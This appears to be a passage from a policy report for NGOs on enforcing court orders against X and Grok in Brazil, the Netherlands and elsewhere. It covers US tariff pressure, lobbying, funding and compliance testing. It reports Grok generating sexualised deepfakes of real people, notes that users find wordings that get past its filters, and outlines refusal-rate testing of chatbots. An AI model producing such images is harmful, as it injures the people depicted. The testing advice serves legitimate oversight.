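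Blaming users doesn't answer a request to change the product, although those who ask for such images are certainly to blame and some have committed crimes. The Amsterdam judge held that xAI could prevent the images because it controls what Grok does, and that an order to prevent them did not depend on whether xAI was liable. The ANPD reasoned similarly that the harm happens only because X chose to build the feature into its platform.

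The companies also say that their safeguards work and that the limits on images of real people had applied "globally" since at least 20 January. They repeated Offlimits' prompts and reported that Grok refused them on X. Both accounts may be true, since a chatbot can refuse a request one day and accept it the next, and xAI may have fixed the fault between the two tests. The judge noticed that the companies listed Grok on X and on its website, but not the separate Grok app.

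The companies' strongest point is that somebody will always find a wording that gets past a filter. An absolute ban with a daily penalty also punishes one failure as heavily as thousands. A fairer order might set a maximum failure rate and have an independent tester measure it. The companies weakened their argument by denying that there was any problem, and by declining to test prompts that mentioned children's ages because the law forbids it. The law is a good reason not to run the test, but without the results they had little basis for saying that such images were impossible.

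In July xAI sued Minnesota to challenge a new state law on AI-generated nudes, according to Magalhães (2026) in *IA de Elon Musk processa estado dos EUA para continuar gerando nudes*.

### Comparing the results

| Place | Who acted | Tool | Days from launch to first official order | Change obtained | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | IT ministry | Notice | 4 | Posts and accounts removed; promise to obey Indian law | Local |
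| Malaysia | Communications regulator | Notices, then a block | 5 for the first notice, 13 for the block | Safeguards added | Possibly worldwide already |
| Indonesia | Communications ministry | Block | 12 | Written commitments | Possibly worldwide already |
| Brazil | Three authorities, after complaints by Idec, Alana and others | Recommendation, then orders | 44, or 22 for the recommendation | Posts and accounts removed; proof and monthly reports demanded | Local |
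| Netherlands | Offlimits | Lawsuit | 87 | Ban with a daily penalty; compliance unclear | People living in the Netherlands |
| South Africa | Moxii Africa | Letters of demand | No order | None known | None |

Governments that could switch Grok off moved fastest. Offlimits took longest, partly because it didn't send its letter until 4 February, but its case took only 50 days from letter to judgment, which is very quick for a lawsuit against three foreign companies. It also obtained the most precise order, with a known penalty for breaching it. Moxii Africa also sent its letters of demand in January, but no regulator or court backed them.

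The table cannot show which government or NGO made X change Grok. By 4 January, when xAI says it tightened its filters for children, India and Malaysia had written to X, and French ministers had reported Grok's images to prosecutors. By 14 January, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, the European Commission had ordered X to keep relevant documents, and Ofcom had opened its investigation. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Advertisers and the press were also watching. Britain and the EU probably mattered most to X because they are much larger markets for it than Malaysia, but X has never said so.

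The Brazilian orders and the Dutch judgment came after the last of X's announced changes, so they can't have caused those changes. Brazil's recommendation came on the date X gives for its worldwide limits, too late to have prompted engineering work that was already finished. These legal actions could still have made X enforce limits it had already promised, but that is doubtful, since Grok was still producing pornographic deepfakes of celebrities and politicians in June, according to *Investigação mostra que IA de Elon Musk continua a gerar nudes falsos* (Salvatico, 2026).

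The countries differed in more than the tool they used. India and Brazil are large markets, and Brazil had already shown it would block X. X has a subsidiary in Brazil but no office in South Africa. If Moxii had complained to a regulator as determined as the ANPD, it might have done better, or X might have ignored the regulator too.

An NGO could find out more by having volunteers in, say, Johannesburg, São Paulo, Delhi and Amsterdam upload the same photographs of consenting adult colleagues at the same hour, with the same prompts, on X, the website and the app. If Grok produced sexualised images in Johannesburg but not in Amsterdam, X would have to explain why South Africans get less protection. If it produced them everywhere, Offlimits could use the Dutch results to claim its daily penalty. No such test seems to have been published, and it would cost little more than a few subscriptions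 to X.

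## Enforcing an order, and the pressure that follows

The Amsterdam judge who ruled for Offlimits set a daily penalty, which can be collected from X's Irish company within the EU. Most claimants who win in Africa, Latin America and South Asia have an order against a company that keeps its money, staff and servers elsewhere. To enforce it, they need to threaten something local that the company badly wants to keep.

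### What a court can threaten

In Brazil and many other civil law countries, a judge can fine a company for every day it disobeys an order, and raise the fine if it is too small to make the company comply. This works only if the company has assets in the country, because American courts will often enforce a foreign award of damages but generally not a foreign fine. An NGO should therefore also seek damages for its clients, who can try to collect them in California.

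Judges in Kenya, India and South Africa rely more on contempt of court, which they can punish with a fine or prison. Contempt works best when the company has someone in the country whom the court can punish. It got results in South Africa, where a Meta official faced prison, and failed in Kenya, where the judge found no deliberate defiance.

Requiring foreign companies to appoint a local representative puts them within reach of the courts, which is why they dislike the requirement. X said it closed its Brazilian office in August 2024 because a judge had threatened its representative with arrest. A safer rule would require the representative to be a company, which a judge can fine but not jail.

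Courts can also freeze a company's bank accounts or, in many countries, money that local advertisers owe it. If that isn't enough, a judge may turn to a related company's assets. As a last resort, the judge can order internet providers to block the service.

### X in Brazil, 2024

Brazil's Supreme Federal Court used nearly all of these tools against X. The dispute escalated in April 2024, when the court ordered X to block certain users and Elon Musk refused, according to JURIST's *Brazil Supreme Court fines X over noncompliance with suspension order* (2024). Justice Alexandre de Moraes issued the orders while running criminal inquiries into disinformation and attacks on Brazil's democratic institutions.

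| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 August | X announces that it is closing its Brazilian office |
| 28 August | Moraes gives X 24 hours to name a legal representative |
| 29 August | Accounts of X and Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, are frozen |
| 30 August | Moraes suspends X until it obeys the court's orders, pays its fines and names a representative |
| 2 September | A panel of five justices upholds the suspension unanimously |
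| 11 September | Moraes moves R$18.35 million from the two companies to the treasury and unfreezes their accounts |
| 18 September | Many Brazilians can reach X again despite the block, and the court imposes a new fine |
| 20 September | X names a representative |
| 1 October | X agrees to pay R$28.6 million |
| 4 October | The court confirms that X has paid into the wrong bank account |
| 8 October | Moraes lifts the suspension, 39 days after ordering it |

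The R$28.6 million, about $5.2 million, covered the R$18.35 million in earlier fines. Most of the rest was a R$10 million penalty for two days on which X was available despite the block. Of the money Moraes seized, R$11.07 million came from Starlink's accounts and R$7.28 million from X's, Congresso em Foco reports. Moraes held the two companies jointly liable because they had the same owner.

Taking money from Starlink was legally bold because Starlink belonged to SpaceX, whose other investors had no say in what X did. SpaceX has since bought xAI, which owns X, so Starlink and X now share a parent and the argument for joint liability is stronger. It may still fail in countries whose law treats each company in a group as separate.

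The block probably did more than the fines to make X comply. When users got back onto X on 18 September, the court had already collected the earlier fines, but X still had no representative. X met the court's conditions only while it was blocked in Brazil, where it had 22 million users, according to a Brazilian Senate hearing. Its rival Bluesky gained more than two million users in the first days of the block, most of them Brazilian.

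The Supreme Court drove all of this. No NGO brought the case or could have started a criminal inquiry. But after X returned, Brazil had a local company to deal with, and the authorities wrote to that company about Grok in January 2026.

### Whether a smaller country could do it

A court in a smaller country could copy the procedure, but would find it harder to get the same result. Kenya and Nigeria also have Starlink customers, so their judges could try to freeze its local accounts. The judges would still need internet providers to obey them and a company that cares about losing the country's market. Nigeria's suspension of Twitter took seven months to produce a deal, and Nepal's ban never got Meta to register.

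A foreign company may also fear the precedent more than the loss of a small market. If it yields to a country of five million users, fifty others can ask for the same. Meta warned that it might withdraw even from Nigeria, one of Africa's largest markets. A small country can probably get a company to appoint a representative or pay a modest fine this way, since either costs the company less than a long absence from the market, but it is much less likely to get a redesigned product.

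### Who a block hurts

Many critics say that blocking punishes users for a company's misconduct. In *Libertà di espressione o libertà di aggressione*, Italian legal scholar Citino writes that Brazil's newspaper association thought the measures against X violated free expression, while others saw the court as defending the legal order against authoritarian populism.

The figures partly support the critics. X paid about 24 cents for each Brazilian user, while those users lost their accounts, contacts and audiences for 39 days. Moraes's order, quoted by his colleague Zanin (2024), also set a fine of R$50,000 a day for people who used a VPN to reach X. The fine for one day's use was almost three years' pay at the minimum wage. It is hard to defend, since those users had not disobeyed any court before the block.

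Yet smaller penalties had already failed, and most users could move to another network. Blocking is much harder to justify for a service that people can't replace. Brazilian judges blocked WhatsApp several times in 2015 and 2016 because it had not handed over users' messages, which the company said it couldn't read. Millions of people lost their main way of calling family or taking orders, though higher courts lifted each block within about a day.

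A court can start by targeting a company's revenue. In January 2021 Turkey banned local companies from advertising on Twitter because it had not appointed a representative, and two months later Twitter agreed to set up a legal entity there. The law is a poor model in other respects, since Turkey's government wanted the representative partly to get critical posts removed. But the ban cost Twitter money without affecting its users' accounts. Where a company has little advertising to lose, a court could block a single feature, as Malaysia and Indonesia did with Grok.

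### The 2025 liability ruling

Eight months after X returned, the same court changed the rules for all platforms in Brazil. It decided on 26 June 2025, by eight votes to three, that the law protecting platforms from liability for users' posts was partly unconstitutional. It settled the details on 17 June 2026, "without altering the overall architecture", as Baker McKenzie's *Brazil STF clarifies liability framework for application providers* describes them. Toffoli, in *Proposta consolidada*, sets out the resulting duties:

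- After a private notice, a platform shares liability with the author for most unlawful posts, unless it checked carefully and had reasonable doubt.
- For paid ads and posts spread by artificial means, the court presumes the platform at fault even without a notice. The platform can rebut this by showing that it acted diligently and promptly.
- It must immediately remove seven kinds of grave content, including child sexual abuse, incitement to terrorism and incitement to racial hatred. It is liable under this rule only for a systemic failure.
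- It must run a complaints channel that non-users can also use, and report every year on notices and advertising.
- It must keep an office and a representative in Brazil. The representative must be a company with full power to answer courts, explain how the platform moderates posts and profiles users, and pay fines.

An NGO needs many examples to prove a systemic failure, because the court says one unlawful post is not enough. The presumption about paid ads is easier to use. A test like the ones Global Witness ran in Kenya and Ethiopia would show which kinds of ad a platform approves, and the NGO could then look for similar ads that real buyers had run.

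The rules favour removal. A platform may owe damages for a post it leaves up, but it owes no compensation if an author gets a judge to restore one it removed. The exception for reasonable doubt reduces this bias, as long as judges accept honest mistakes.

### American tariffs

Thirteen days after the 2025 ruling, Donald Trump threatened Brazil with a 50% tariff. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, says he gave three reasons: a supposed trade deficit, the trial of former president Jair Bolsonaro, and the court's rulings on platform liability. Correio Braziliense (2025) reports that the US Treasury then imposed financial sanctions on Moraes, accusing him of censorship and politically motivated prosecutions. The Treasury lifted them that December.

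The US Supreme Court struck down the 50% tariff in February 2026 because the administration had no power to impose tariffs under emergency law, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unveils 25 pct tariffs on certain goods from Brazil* (2026). By then the US Trade Representative (USTR) had spent months investigating Brazil under section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows penalties for unfair trade practices. In its 1 June finding, USTR (2026) objected to secret court orders to remove political content, fines, frozen accounts and the shutdown of a site. These include nearly all the measures used against X.

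A 25% US tariff on some Brazilian goods took effect on 22 July, with coffee and beef exempt. When Trade Representative Jamieson Greer announced it, he accused Brazil of "punishing U.S. technology companies for refusing to censor political speech" (USTR, 2026). Correio da Manhã's *Após tarifaço, governo acelera reação e adia uso da Lei da Reciprocidade* (2026) reports that Brazil's government expected the tariff to cut exports by $7.4 billion, though the figure may instead be the value of all the goods covered. Even a small fraction of $7.4 billion would far exceed the $5.2 million that X paid, and the cost falls on exporters who had nothing to do with the dispute.

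In late November the United States proposed a further 10% tariff on finished aircraft and sugar. *Governo avalia que novo tarifaço dos EUA busca proteger big techs* (León, 2026) reports that Brazil's government sees the proposal partly as a warning against regulating technology companies. Brazil's lower house may vote this year on a bill regulating competition in digital markets. The government thinks Washington also wants a deal on rare earths, and says it will not give in.

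Technology is only one reason for the tariffs. The investigation also covered ethanol, deforestation, counterfeit goods and Pix, Brazil's public payment system. Xinhua's *Brazil rejects new U.S. tariffs, to take action at WTO* (2026) describes a separate 12.5% tariff that concerns forced labour and applies to dozens of countries. Melinda St. Louis of Public Citizen told the July hearing that Brazil's rules on social media and payments did not violate section 301 (*Written Testimony of Melinda St Louis*, 2026).

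So far the pressure has not visibly changed Brazil's platform rules. The country's Supreme Court confirmed its liability ruling 16 days after the American finding. A smaller exporter may find it harder to resist such pressure.

Bangladesh, which depends on selling clothes to Americans, signed a trade agreement with the United States on 9 February 2026. The *Bangladesh - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) bars it from imposing digital taxes that discriminate against American companies or taking measures that discriminate against American digital products. Bangladesh must also ensure the free transfer of data "across trusted borders" for business. If the United States thinks Bangladesh has broken any provision, it may, after consultations, restore the higher tariff it announced in April 2025.

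Sylhet Mirror's *Trade Agreement* adds that Bangladesh must revise or repeal several digital and telecoms rules and consider American input on its data protection law. SANEM (2026), a think tank in Dhaka, warned that the agreement could limit the country's control over its digital policy and advised renegotiating it. It is unclear whether the agreement is in force. The tariff threat also looks weaker than at signing, because the US Supreme Court ruled against emergency tariffs later that month. The United States could still use section 301, as it did with Brazil.

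The agreement forbids Bangladesh to demand source code as a condition of doing business, but lets a regulator or court demand code or an algorithm for a specific investigation or case. Its bans on discrimination still allow Bangladesh to apply one rule to every company, so an NGO there should ask for remedies that would bind Chinese and Bangladeshi platforms as well as American ones. It should also ask for orders to be made public, because secrecy was one of the American complaints about Brazil.

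### Lobbying against local rules

Companies had asked for some of this pressure. In October 2024 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose funders include Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, sent the US Trade Representative a report on foreign trade barriers. Agência Pública's *How Trump's trade war with Brazil serves Big Tech's interests* (2025) summarises its section on Brazil. The CCIA asked the US government to:

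- make sure that rules on local representatives did not "unjustly hinder" American companies or lead to more blocks like the one on X;
- press Brazil to accept American privacy protections as adequate, which would ease the transfer of Brazilians' data.

It also said Brazil's AI bill could "severely restrict US AI developers" and complained that the bill would make them pay for Brazilian content used in training.

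The CCIA welcomed the section 301 investigation minutes after Trump announced it. That does not prove that the report caused the investigation. Agência Pública says only that the report may have influenced it, and Trump had his own reasons for confronting Brazil, above all Bolsonaro's trial.

In Kenya, Uber and Bolt lobbied the government directly after the transport regulator proposed a 15% cap on the commission that ride-hailing companies take from drivers. Uber was charging 25% and Bolt 20%. According to *Kenya*, a study by the Dutch research group SOMO, Uber called the cap "the most prohibitive in the world" in letters that Kenya's parliament published, and both companies argued that it would destroy tens of thousands of economic opportunities. The final cap, in 2022, was 18%. Uber went to court to stop it, then withdrew the case after drivers went on strike.

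Supporters also cited job losses to justify the bill that would shield the foreign clients of Kenyan outsourcing firms from workers' lawsuits. Aaron Cheruiyot, the Senate majority leader, wrote that industry players had insisted on the change and called it "their ask to us as a country". Meta denies lobbying for the bill. SOMO suggests that Meta may not have needed to, since the outsourcing firms had made clear that the work could go elsewhere. Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, is challenging the bill in court because the public had no say in it.

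NGOs can use the same documents, since parliaments often publish written submissions and the US Trade Representative puts comments on proposed tariffs online. If a company tells the US government that a rule is unworkable but tells a local judge that it already complies, the contradiction is useful evidence.

### Money and safety

A grant usually lasts one to three years. Daniel Motaung's suit against Meta has already lasted longer than that, so an NGO running a similar case has to raise funds two or three times. Winning may not replenish those funds, as Offlimits and the NGOs that won against World in Kenya found.

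Foreign donors have become less reliable. The United States froze most foreign aid in January 2025, and in March Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it had cancelled 83% of the programmes run by its aid agency, USAID. Britain is cutting aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027, and Germany and France have also made cuts. Some of this money had supported human rights and digital rights groups, though nobody seems to have counted the technology cases that stopped as a result. American public money was always an awkward way to pay for suits against American companies, and is now unlikely to be available for them.

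An NGO should keep enough money in reserve to finish any case it files, or agree beforehand that another group will take over. It should also budget for the year after judgment, when it has to check whether the company obeys the order.

Foreign money carries a legal risk too. Amnesty International closed its Indian operation in 2020 after the government froze its bank accounts. Local donations are smaller but harder for a government to cut off.

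People who campaign against platforms can also become targets. In December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. They included Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, and the two leaders of HateAid, a German NGO that helps victims of online abuse. A lawyer in Nairobi or Dhaka who needs to travel to meet American co-counsel could also be barred.

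Claimants often receive abuse on the platform they are suing. Before filing, the NGO should remove home addresses from the court papers where the rules allow it, and help claimants lock down their accounts. If two lawyers work on the case and a copy of the file is kept in another country, an arrest or a raid won't end the case.

### Checking that the company obeys

Kenya's cap on ride-hailing commissions shows why a win needs checking. Uber said in 2022 that it would lower its commission to 18%. In November 2025 the Transport Workers Union gave notice that it would sue Uber and Bolt for allegedly taking more. Drivers can check this themselves. On a fare of 1,000 shillings, the company may keep 180, compared with 250 at the old rate. A few hundred receipts, collected every month from drivers in several towns, would show whether the companies are keeping to the cap.

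Testing a chatbot or image generator takes more requests than most people expect. If an NGO sends 20 forbidden requests and the product refuses them all, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. After 100 refusals the upper limit is about 3%, and after 300 it is about 1%. These figures assume that the requests resemble those real users make, so testers should vary the wording.

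The NGO should run the test before the judgment, on the day the order takes effect, a month later and again after six months. Without a result from before the judgment, the company can say that nothing was ever wrong. The later rounds can show whether an update has removed a safeguard.

The order should set deadlines. When Moraes lifted the suspension of X, he gave the telecoms regulator 24 hours to report back, according to A Gazeta do Acre's *Moraes autoriza X a voltar a operar no Brasil* (2024). An NGO can ask the court to make the company report after seven days, 30 days and six months. In common law countries, it should also ask for "liberty to apply", a clause that lets either side return to the same judge without starting a new case.

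If the order provides for an independent inspection, the company should pay for it but the court should choose the inspector. Brazil's new yearly transparency reports offer another check, because an NGO that logs every notice it sends can compare its total with the total the company reports and report any discrepancy to the judge.
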